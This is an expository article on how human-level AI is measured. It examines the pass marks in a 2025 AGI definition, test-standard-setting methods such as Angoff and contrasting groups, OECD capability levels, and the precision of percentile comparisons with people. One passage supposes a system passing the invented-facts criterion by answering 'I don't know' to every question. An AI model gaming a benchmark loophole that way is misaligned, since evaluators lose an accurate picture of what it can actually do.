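If *p* is one in five, she has a 10% chance of full marks in science, 18% in history and 26% in social science. She is about two and a half times as likely to get full marks in social science as in science only because social science has more subjects. Real candidates who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so their actual chances would differ from these, but an area with more subjects would still be easier.

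The pass mark for writing is much lower. The GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, scores essays from 0 to 6. A 4 earns all 3 points for writing, from single sentences to whole essays, and even GPT-4 got all 3. The average applicant scores about 3.5, so a 4 is only a little above average in a group made up mostly of graduates and students about to graduate. That is close to what most people would expect of a well-educated adult.

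### Levels without a stated source

Another 27 points depend on levels that Hendrycks and colleagues set without explaining the choice. Some of them are:

| Ability | Required result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Over 85% on PIQA (everyday physics) and over 80% on moral questions | 2 |
| Reading a long document | Over 55% on LongBench v2, and invented claims in under 1% of cases on another test | 1 |
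| Arithmetic | Over 95% on GSM8K (word problems) | 2 |
| Planning | At least 90% on two sets of planning problems | 1 |
| Adapting to a new rule | Fewer than 15 errors in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 1 |
| Avoiding invented facts | Under 5% on SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4 |
| Visual reasoning | Over 80% on each of five tests | 2 |

Almost all of the percentages in this group are multiples of five, which suggests that somebody chose them by judgement. They resemble the pass marks that Glass described as set by counting backwards from 100%. Some may reflect human results on the same tests, but the appendices don't give any such results. The paper doesn't report using any of the formal methods for setting pass marks.

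The percentages also show little about how strict the marks are. Scoring over 55% on LongBench v2 may well be harder than scoring over 95% on GSM8K, just as the New Jersey pupils found one layout of addition problems much harder than another.

In the card-sorting test, a person has to work out the sorting rule when told only whether each choice was right, and the rule later changes without warning. Even a perfect player can't know about a change until she makes a mistake, so it is sensible to allow some errors. Whether allowing 15 errors is generous depends on how many cards and rule changes the chosen version of the test has.

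The pass mark for invented facts is worth 4 points, more than any other single result on a dataset, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 reached it. As written, a system could reach it by answering "I don't know" to every question, since it would invent nothing and the appendix sets no minimum number of correct answers. A sensible grader would refuse to give credit for this, but she would be adding a requirement that isn't in the appendix.

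How the pass marks combine can matter as much as how high they are. A system must pass all five visual reasoning tests to earn any points for that ability. If it had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently, its chance of passing all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. Visual perception also has five tasks, but proficiency in one earns 2 points and proficiency in all five earns 4, so a system that can do four tasks gets the same credit as a system that can do one. Science gives credit for passing any two subjects, so a system can earn it despite being weak in the others.

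### The average adult

The pass marks for speed and one part of memory refer directly to the well-educated adult. The ten speed tasks, worth 1 point each, include reaction time, copying text and moving a mouse pointer. The system earns each point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it. The memory part covers six kinds of fluency, also worth 1 point each, and tests how quickly the system can produce ideas, words or drawings, usually in 60 seconds. It earns each of these points by matching the typical well-educated adult.

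Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how fast or fluent this adult is. For example, they ask a system to list as many uses of a pencil as it can in a minute, but don't say how many a typical adult lists. A grader would have to test people or find published results for a similar group. This hardly matters for some tasks, such as reading speed, where the suggested test times how soon a system starts to answer a prompt of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would take a person hours to read. For reaction time or mouse use, where GPT-5 was slow, a grader would need the human figure once systems got close to it.

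The exception is a naming task based on the Stroop effect. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word itself names a different colour, and the system's delay has to be under 90 milliseconds. This is a difference between two times:

Stroop effect = average time when word and colour conflict − average time when they match

A system that took ten seconds in both cases would have a Stroop effect of zero and meet the requirement, though it would be very slow at naming things.

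The rules for speed, fluency and induction are enough to estimate what people would earn on those 20 points. Imagine that evaluators tested every well-educated adult. On each of the 16 speed and fluency tasks, about half of them would reach the average, so together they would average about 8 points out of 16. (Reaction times have a long tail of slow results, so slightly more than half might beat the mean.) If the percentiles for induction refer to the same adults, 40% of them would earn 1 point in each format and 10% would earn 2:

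average points per format = 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6

With two formats, that makes 1.2 points out of 4. In total, well-educated adults would average about 9.2 points out of 20, or 46%.

An imaginary adult who was exactly average at everything would do far better, with 16 points for speed and fluency and 2 for induction, or 90%. The two results differ so much because falling slightly short on a task loses the whole point, while being far above average earns nothing extra. Real people are above average at some things and below average at others, so they lose points that the imaginary adult keeps. An AI system with uneven abilities loses points in the same way, and most well-educated people would share part of its gap from 100%.

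### Tasks with examples but no number

For the remaining 36 points, the appendices describe a task, give a few examples and leave the grader to decide whether the system can do it. These points include nearly all of long-term memory storage, most of working memory, image and video generation, voice, music, probability and calculus.

For some tasks, a numerical pass mark would add little. Most listeners can tell whether a voice sounds robotic, and a system that can't repeat four words in order has clearly failed. Long-term memory is harder to judge. In a typical task, the system reads a new 3,000-word story, has the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot in a new session. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to look for the main events, motives and conflicts rather than exact sentences, but don't say how many of these plot points the system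 has to remember.

In 2025 this made no difference, because both systems scored zero. It will matter for systems that remember part of the story. One grader might give the point for the outline of the plot, while another might expect every major character's motives. Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and its ten points could then depend largely on the grader.

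The only numerical pass mark in that appendix is strict. After 48 hours' worth of experiences, a system should be able to recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% recall (the share of the listed words it names) and at least 90% precision (the share of the words it names that were on the list). Few people could do that two days after seeing 20 words, unless they had practised.

### An uneven standard

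The required level of ability varies widely, even within mathematics. Each of the five parts of mathematics gives 1 point for a rudimentary level and 2 for proficiency. In arithmetic, proficiency means solving problems such as how many pens Janet has after buying several bags of them. In algebra and geometry, it means solving problems from the state and national rounds of MathCounts, a contest for American middle-school pupils aged about 13. Most well-educated adults would find these problems difficult.

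Probability requires undergraduate calculations. In one example, an airline has accepted 12 bookings for 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. The flight is overbooked if at least four of those five turn up, which can happen in 5 + 1 of 32 equally likely ways, so the probability is 6/32, or 18.75%. Calculus goes further, to functions of several variables. One question asks for the critical points, where the slope is zero in every direction, of:

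*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*³ − 6*xy* + *y*² + 6*x* + 3*y* − 5

(There are two, at *x* = 1, *y* = 3/2 and at *x* = 5, *y* = 27/2.) Many people with good degrees in law or history have never learned the method.

An adult needs only average reactions to earn a point for reaction time, but must be in the top tenth to get full marks for pattern puzzles and must know university mathematics to get full marks for calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues associate a score of 100% with a "highly proficient" person, and these requirements fit that person better than they fit the typical adult in their speed tests.

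In the cognitive profile, GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 out of 10 in speed. It was certainly better at mathematics, but the size of the gap has no clear meaning because the pass marks are uneven. Full marks in mathematics put a system far above most well-educated adults, while full marks in speed put it level with the average one. If the mathematics questions had required only what an average graduate can do, GPT-4 might have scored much more than 4. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of percentiles for one group of people, which avoids this problem.

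### The defence: tasks matter more than datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They define each ability by tasks and treat datasets as aids to judging whether a system can do them. They argue that fixed datasets rarely cover a whole ability, so a definition based on tasks should last longer. They write that reaching a pass mark on a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. They also say graders should use the best tests available at the time, and should rephrase questions or write similar ones in case a company has trained its system on the originals.

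This is a good answer to complaints about a particular dataset. If 32 sets of questions are too few to establish human performance on FANToM, a grader can test theory of mind in some other way. She can also reject a system that passes SimpleQA by refusing to answer, and withhold the points from one that has memorised the AP exams, whatever grade it gets.

But changing the dataset doesn't settle how well a system has to do. A better test of theory of mind would need a new pass mark, and whoever set it would have to decide again which people to test and whether to use their average, their best result or something else. The principle also has exceptions. In the appendices, the stated result is enough for the AP and GRE exams, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, deduction, card sorting and one test of working memory, once the system has passed checks for memorisation and robustness. These abilities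 are worth 19 points, and the score for them depends largely on the choice of pass mark.

Graders may differ on the tasks that have no numerical pass mark, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the descriptions and examples are clear enough for people to do their own grading, and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. This is fair if the grader publishes the system's answers along with the points, since anyone who disagrees about a story or a drawing can then look at it. Totals from different graders are harder to compare. If a system scores 57% with one grader, it would score 51% with another who withheld 6 of the 36 points available for these tasks but otherwise agreed. The same grader would need to score both an old system and a new one to show that the new one is better.

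## Setting a fixed standard of mastery

Testing specialists have spent decades working out how to set pass marks for school tests and professional licences, and anyone defining AGI could borrow their methods. Zieky and Perie describe eight in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the American testing company ETS. All eight rely on judgement, and Zieky and Perie say bluntly that there are no "true" cut scores for a perfect panel to find. A good method lets others challenge the judgement. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to keep records as if they will later have to reconstruct and defend every step.

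### The Angoff method

William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971, crediting the idea to Ledyard Tucker. It works as follows:

1. The organisers choose the judges. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15, who should know both the subject and the kind of people who take the test.
2. The judges agree on a description of the barely qualified person, the weakest performer who still deserves to pass. Picturing the average qualified person instead would set the mark too high.
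3. Each judge estimates this person's chance of answering each question correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can picture 100 barely qualified people and estimate how many would get it right, which Ricker, in a critical review of the method, describes as the usual instruction. On a question with four options, the estimate should normally be at least 25%, since anyone can guess.
4. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question.
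5. They add up the averages. The sum is the score they expect from a barely qualified person, and it becomes the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
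| Total | 3.50 | 4.15 | 2.85 | 3.5 |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. Judge B alone would have set it at 83%, and Judge C at 57%. Without Judge C, the mark would have been 76.5%, and without Judge B, 63.5%. A system that scored 72% would therefore pass, but would have failed if Judge C had been absent.

A larger panel reduces the influence of each judge. The organisers can also use the median of the judges' totals instead of the mean. If Judge C had given every question a 20% chance, her total would have been 1 and the mean would have dropped to 2.88, or 58%, but the median would still have been 3.5. A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest totals and average the rest. Zieky and Perie advise telling the judges about this beforehand, in case those with extreme standards feel singled out.

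They also recommend that the judges discuss the first few questions. The judges with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and everyone may then revise their estimates. The organisers often then show the judges how real people did on the questions and how many would have failed under the provisional mark. This keeps the estimates realistic, but it also moves a supposedly absolute standard closer to what people actually achieve.

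About half of barely qualified people will score below even a perfectly estimated mark, because the mark is the score expected from such a person. On a test with 100 questions, 20 at each of the five difficulty levels in the example, a barely qualified person would score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 if the answers are independent. A score of 73% on one run is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is above the standard.

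### Doubts about the judges

The estimates are open to question. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it "practically impossible" to estimate how likely a minimally acceptable person is to answer each question. Zieky and Perie are less critical, but they advise anyone using the method to check the mark against real results and to be ready to abandon it.

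Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the principle because they think judges should consider how important it is to know the answer, rather than how hard barely qualified people find the question. For example, a doctor has to know which drug combinations kill, even if half of new doctors would get the question wrong. An Angoff panel that estimated those doctors' chance of answering correctly at 50% would be accurate, but would set a dangerously low standard.

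Language models can make the same estimates cheaply. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, a panel of models set a pass mark of 64.48% for one medical exam, compared with 64.67% from the teaching staff. The same 52 of 73 students passed under either mark. This agreement is impressive, but it comes from a single exam. An AI company that used its own models to set the pass mark for its own models would need to show that human judges would set a similar one.

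Zieky and Perie call the panel's figure provisional because policymakers may raise or lower it, depending on which mistake they consider worse. Licensing an incompetent pilot is worse than making a competent one retake the test, so a pilots' exam should have a high passing mark. For the same reason, a single definition of AGI can't suit every purpose. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should set the mark low, because overlooking one could be disastrous, but an evaluator deciding whether to rely on a system for medical advice should set it high.

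### The contrasting-groups method

The contrasting-groups method uses real people instead of imaginary ones. The organisers find people whom others have already judged qualified or unqualified, give them the same test, and plot each group's scores as a curve. The pass mark is the score at which the two curves cross.

Suppose that the qualified people average 80%, the unqualified average 60%, and both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both curves have the same area, they cross halfway between the averages:

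pass mark = (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%

That mark fails 16% of the qualified people and passes 16% of the unqualified. If the organisers plot numbers of people instead, the curves cross closer to the smaller group's average. With 300 qualified people and 700 unqualified, they cross at about 74%. Using this as the pass mark misclassifies about 139 people instead of 159, but it fails 28% of the qualified. The organisers again have to decide which mistakes matter most.

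To use the method for "well-educated adult", evaluators would first need a written description of such a person, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not use a college degree as the criterion. They would recruit several hundred adults with varied schooling and ask people who knew them well, such as former teachers or colleagues, to judge whether each fitted the description. Zieky and Perie require these judges to know the person's current skills, ignore irrelevant traits such as punctuality, and not see the test scores. The evaluators would then test all the adults and find the crossing for each ability separately.

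This should work well for calculus or essay writing, but it would probably fail for abilities that depend little on schooling. If well-educated adults averaged 51% on a test of reaction speed and everyone else averaged 49%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, a mark of 50% would misclassify 46% of each group, hardly better than chance. The evaluators could instead decide what score is good enough for that one ability, but then "well-educated" would have no role in the standard.

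An Angoff panel would avoid this problem, because judges can estimate how an adult who only just counts as well-educated would do at anything. But if 13 judges met for two days on each of ten abilities, the work would take 260 judge-days. A company that spends billions on training AI could easily pay for that, but it would be a large expense for a university group.

### How far the methods disagree

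Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, tried three methods of setting a pass mark on one test. Forty clinicians practised giving a lung medicine to a simulated newborn through a thin tube, and two assessors scored each attempt out of 50. Five experts set a pass mark using the Angoff method. The third, the borderline-group method, sets the pass mark at the typical score of people the assessors consider neither a clear pass nor a clear fail.

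| Method | Reported pass mark |
|---|---|
| Angoff | 70.6% |
| Contrasting groups | 66% |
| Borderline group | 63.4% |

The real gap seems wider. The borderline figure corresponds to 31.70 points, but that is the average of all 40 attempts in the researchers' results. The 13 borderline attempts averaged 29.42 points, which would make the mark 58.8%, almost 12 percentage points below the Angoff mark.

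The contrasting-groups mark depended on who counted as experienced. The researchers defined this as having done the procedure more than five times, but only six of the 40 people had. When they instead counted the 17 people who had done more than ten intubations, a related procedure, as experienced, the mark fell from 66% to 62%. Rostoker and colleagues recommended 35 points out of 50, close to the Angoff figure, partly because a higher mark is safer for patients, which is a sensible reason but doesn't come from any of the three methods.

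Such disagreement is normal. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* cites one comparison in which the Angoff mark differed significantly from the contrasting-groups mark and another in which it didn't. It concludes that studies mostly find different marks. Some specialists see nothing wrong with this, because the methods require judges to do different things. The measurement theorist Robert Brennan, whom the paper quotes, saw "little logical or empirical justification" for expecting the results to agree.

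He may be right, but evaluators still have to choose one mark. They could use two methods and publish both results. If the methods give marks of 59% and 71%, the disagreement doesn't matter for a system that scores 90%, but nobody knows whether a system that scores 65% has reached the standard.

### A mastery score tied to peers

A fixed standard can also produce a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used set of tests of mental abilities and school achievement, include a Relative Proficiency Index. It estimates how often a person would succeed at tasks that typical people of the same age get right 90% of the time, a common benchmark for mastery. A score of 75/90 means the person would probably get about 75% of those tasks right.

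The index uses logits, a unit for both a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A chance of success expressed in logits is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. As *Relative Proficiency* sets out, the formula is:

RPI = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *m* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))))

Here *a* is the person's ability, *m* is the average ability of her peers, and *p* is the peers' chance of success, normally 0.9. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, or about 2.2 logits. If her ability is 1.1 logits below average, subtracting that leaves 1.1 logits, so her odds of success are 3 to 1, a 75% chance.

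A percentile can't provide this information. A person one standard deviation below average is at about the 16th percentile whether people differ a little or a lot in the ability. If the standard deviation is 0.5 logits, her index is 85/90, and she can do nearly everything her peers can. If it is 2 logits, her index is 55/90, and she would struggle with much of what they find easy.

Riverside Insights, which publishes the tests, lists the index separately from norm-referenced scores such as percentiles in its *Woodcock Johnson IV Score Interpretation Chart*. But calculating the index requires first testing the peers, so it describes mastery of a standard that comes from people.

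The psychologist Kevin McGrew co-wrote both the Woodcock–Johnson tests and the 2025 definition of AGI, but the definition doesn't use the index, though it would have suited the purpose. Readers can't tell from GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for working memory how it would do on an ordinary memory task, whereas "55/90 relative to well-educated adults" would give them a rough idea.

However, there are good reasons to leave the index out. Evaluators would have to give the tasks to a large sample of people to measure how difficult each one is. The formula also assumes that a task that is harder for one test-taker is harder for the rest, which often isn't true of AI systems. A system with an index of 75/90 might get every verbal question right and most of the visual ones wrong, so the index would predict its results badly on both.

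The index is also uninformative for very able test-takers, because it can't go above 100/90. For them, *Relative Proficiency* suggests reporting how often typical peers would succeed at tasks that the test-taker gets right 90% of the time. For a person about 5.5 logits above average, that figure is only 3.6%.

### The OECD's described levels

Some standards describe what each level requires without setting a pass mark in points. For example, the AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover nine domains with five levels each. The OECD's technical report also includes a tenth draft scale, for consciousness, which is not among the released indicators.

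Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as searching the web by keyword. At level 5, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, an AI system can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Experts rated the best systems of November 2024 as follows:

| Level | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

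These ratings predate most of today's reasoning models and agents, so they are of little use for judging current AI. The OECD team planned a first update for early 2026, according to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The OECD's later *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and made updating them a priority for the year. In 2026 the team also published a paper that compares the nine scales with what different occupations require, which is different from rating new systems.

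The descriptions are easy to read. At level 4 of the social scale, for example, a system can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. A policymaker can picture these abilities far more easily than a score of 85.4% on a test of social understanding.

Deciding whether a system has reached a level is harder, because the overview requires "most aspects" of the described ability while the chapter on methods refers to all of them. Language models reached level 3 in language even though the experts found that the models invented facts, couldn't keep learning and weren't good at rigorous analysis. A stricter panel could have given them a 2 on the same evidence.

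The nine ratings also draw on different systems, so together they don't describe any single one. Creativity got a level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models were at level 2.

A level also does not mean the same thing in every domain. The experts expected AI to stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they placed a closely related ability, the critical evaluation of knowledge, at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others compare it with experts.

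The OECD suggests that reaching level 5, the top level, on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but on some scales no human reaches that level. The full descriptions require a level 5 system to pick up any language "on the fly" from small amounts of data, to have unlimited social memory, and to combine knowledge of science, law, education and medicine when solving problems.

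This benchmark also requires success on every scale separately. Zieky and Perie warn that under such a rule, who passes depends on the least reliable measurement. The OECD's experts had few formal tests of social interaction or creativity and relied largely on judgement in those domains, so whether an AI counts as AGI could depend on the domains with the weakest evidence.

### The case for fixed standards

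A fixed standard, unlike a percentile, doesn't depend on how other test-takers perform. *Standard setting* compares two pass marks for the same 78 exam candidates. When the pass mark was one standard deviation below the candidates' average, 12 of them failed. When seven clinicians set it by the Angoff method, all 78 passed. The 12 had reached the level that the clinicians thought necessary, and failed under the first rule only because other candidates did better. When the pass mark depends on the candidates' average, somebody fails almost every year, however good the teaching.

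An Angoff standard can also stay the same when the questions change. If the evaluator in the earlier example replaced the hardest question (average estimate 0.5) with an easy one (0.9), the pass mark would rise from 3.5 (70%) to 3.9 (78%), but passing would still require the same ability. A rule such as "85% on this dataset" doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the questions.

A good fixed standard also helps people predict what a system can do. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the example of a program that solves mazes. Its success rate depends on how many easy mazes the tester includes, but the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve does not. A user can use that size to judge which mazes she can trust the program to solve. Testers can measure both figures without comparing the program with people.

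### The judgement about people

Critics reply that every fixed standard rests on an unstated judgement about what people can do. Zieky and Perie agree, writing that all cut scores "are ultimately based on norms" and that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because nobody can.

But some standards depend mainly on what a task requires. *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* quotes a professional rule that the pass mark for a licence should depend on the knowledge and skills needed for acceptable performance in the occupation. The precision needed to land an airliner safely doesn't change when a year's trainees are poor. Evaluators can also set standards for machines that no human could meet. An engineer could reasonably require a robot to run a three-minute mile, though it would be absurd to demand that of pupils.

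A standard based on what a task requires doesn't depend on human level. A bank that wants software to make fewer than one error in a million transactions doesn't need to know how many errors a clerk makes. But someone who claims that a system matches a well-educated adult does need to know what such adults can do, and the standard is then entirely a judgement about people. The problem is that an evaluator who writes only "85%" hides that judgement. If she writes "85%, because 12 judges expected this of a barely well-educated adult, with individual marks from 74% to 93%", readers can see how much the mark depends on the panel.

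## Placing a system in the distribution of human scores

Setting a fixed standard requires a judgment about what people can do. An evaluator can instead test a sample of people and count how many the AI system outscores. Burnell and colleagues describe how to do this for each of their ten faculties, from choosing the tasks to drawing the profile.

### From tasks to percentiles

The evaluator first collects several tasks for each faculty. Each task should depend on only one faculty as far as possible, or a low score in reasoning may reflect poor vision. Formats should vary, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write an answer. Difficulty should vary too, and some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI. The evaluator keeps the questions private, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and results.

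A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in search engine or calculator. But if the system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of how well it searches. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

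The software around a model can greatly affect its score. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the player explores an unfamiliar environment and must work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. People naturally remember their reasoning between moves, so the second condition is arguably closer to how people play.

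Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This doesn't put Astra at the 96th percentile, because a player can be slightly better than the median on nearly every level and still trail 40% of the other players on each one.

To get a percentile, the evaluator gives the system and every person one score for each faculty, then counts how many people the system outscores. The simplest way to compute each score is to average the task scores. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how hard those questions are.

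On a short test, many people may get the same score as the system. If 600 of 1,000 people score lower, 150 score the same and 250 score higher, the system is at the 60th percentile when ties don't count. Counting half of the ties as lower scores puts it at the 67.5th. Either rule is reasonable, but evaluators should say which one they used.

### Three hypothetical profiles

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of result. A system may score below the human median on at least one faculty, in which case they expect it to struggle in some real situations. It may score above the median on all ten faculties. Or it may score at the 99th percentile on all ten, which they say would show that it can match almost anyone in the sample. They mention beating everyone in the sample as a somewhat stronger requirement, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

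The second and third profiles are more demanding than they look, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow normal curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly high. Then:

share of people above the median on all *k* faculties = 1 / (*k* + 1)

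With ten faculties, that is one person in 11, or about 9%. The other 91% have the first profile, which Burnell and colleagues associate with "significant cognitive weaknesses". On the same assumptions, only about one person in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, so a system with the third profile would be far more exceptional than "better than 99% of people" suggests.

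As of early December 2026, DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a profile of a real system, or the human data for one. In March it launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for evaluations of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues, who announced the contest, thought existing tests were most lacking in these five areas. The results were due on 1 June. Entrants could try out their evaluations on leading AI models, but the announcement offered them no sample of people, so someone would still have to test humans on the tasks from good entries.

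### What existing human baselines leave out

Evaluators can't easily take human data from existing benchmarks instead. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models that handle both images and text. A language model found the relevant passages, and one researcher then checked every entry. No human baseline was given in 52 of the reports. Of the other 49, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave their screen resolution.

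These details affect people's scores. Someone who has ten seconds to find a small object in a blurry picture will miss things she would find in a minute on a good screen. Without the details, nobody can repeat the human test under the same conditions or tell whether the AI system had an advantage. The audit covers only benchmarks with images, so reporting may be better elsewhere. A percentile requires individual scores, or at least their distribution, so even a well-documented average would not be enough to calculate one.

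*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models know dangerous chemistry and biology, lists what a report should include about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, statistics on their performance, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why. These requirements would be a sensible minimum for other fields too.

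### How precise is a percentile?

A percentile from a sample is an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different one. If the people are a random sample, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of the population that the system beats and *n* is the number of people tested. These are the standard errors in percentile points:

| True percentile | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
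|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 90th | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 99th | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In a sample of 100 people, a system at the median would usually land between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A sample of that size is enough to tell a poor system from a good one, but not to show that a system is above the median.

At the 99th percentile, an error of 0.3 percentage points is large relative to the 1% of people who score higher than the system. A sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of them, so the 95% interval for their share of the population runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, or from one person in 250 to one in 60. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them, in which case the system would seem to outscore everyone.

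Testing ten faculties makes misclassification more likely. With a sample of 100 people, a system that is truly at the 55th percentile on every faculty has about a 16% chance of scoring below the median on any one of them. If the ten errors were independent, it would have only about an 18% chance of scoring above the median on all ten, so the evaluator would probably report a weakness that doesn't exist. With 1,000 people, its chance of scoring above the median on all ten would be about 99%.

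The formula accounts only for chance differences in who ends up in a random sample. A panel of volunteers can match the country in age, sex and schooling and still include too many people who enjoy puzzles. Testing more volunteers of the same kind doesn't correct this bias.

Burnell and colleagues list three other sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended faculty, and variation in the system's answers. Uncertainty from task quality can easily exceed the error from sampling people. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave AI models several tests with only 18 questions each. On one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 66.7% right, with a 95% interval from 44.4% to 88.9%.

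Suppose people averaged 60% on the same test and their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. The model's score would put it at the 67th percentile, but the interval around that percentile would run from the 15th to the 97th. Even with 500 questions, it would run from the 57th to the 76th. These intervals are too wide if people and the model find the same questions hard, because a hard set would lower everyone's scores and leave the model's rank much the same. If they find different questions hard, less of the error cancels out.

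Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. On short questions, its answers may barely change. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments, mostly on everyday reasoning, and ran each question ten times. The repeated answers clustered so tightly that the researchers asked the models to estimate the spread of human answers instead. Running one model ten times is therefore a poor substitute for testing ten people, though it shows how consistent that model is.

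Small error rates add up when a user needs the right answer every time. DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, announced in November (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*), tests reliability with 544 easy prompts. The prompts form 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time. If a system had a 98% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 92% of the time.

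To compute a percentile, the evaluator should average the system's scores across runs rather than keep the best one, unless people also get several attempts. A system that solves a problem half the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in ten tries.

Averaging the system's runs reduces the noise in its score, but each person usually takes the test only once, so the human scores still include the effects of tiredness and lucky guesses. This noise spreads the human scores out and pulls the system's percentile towards the middle. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in human scores, a system that is truly better than 97.7% of people will appear to be better than only 96.3%.

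When the errors are independent, their squares add up:

total error = √(people² + tasks² + runs²)

Suppose the standard error is 1.6 points from the choice of people, 10 from the choice of tasks and 3 from the system's runs, which gives a combined standard error of 10.6 points. Testing four times as many people would reduce it only to 10.5, while using four times as many tasks would roughly halve it. None of these formulas includes the error from tasks that measure the wrong thing.

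### Adult intelligence tests

Evaluators can avoid recruiting people by using a test that already has norms. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, did this with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test. Its publisher has tested a large sample of people in each age range, so a psychologist can look up how any score compares with the scores of people the same age. Galatzer-Levy later co-wrote the DeepMind framework.

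The researchers turned the questions into prompts and gave them to ten AI models. Two trained clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared them with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The percentiles for seven of the ten models were:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.8 | 99.5 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | Above 99.9 | Below 0.1 |
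| GPT-4o | 99.7 | Above 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini Nano | 23 | 37 | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 | 99.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | Above 99.9 | Below 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |

Perceptual reasoning covers visual tasks such as completing a pattern. The researchers left out the tests of speed and a test that requires moving blocks by hand, so they couldn't calculate an overall IQ for any model.

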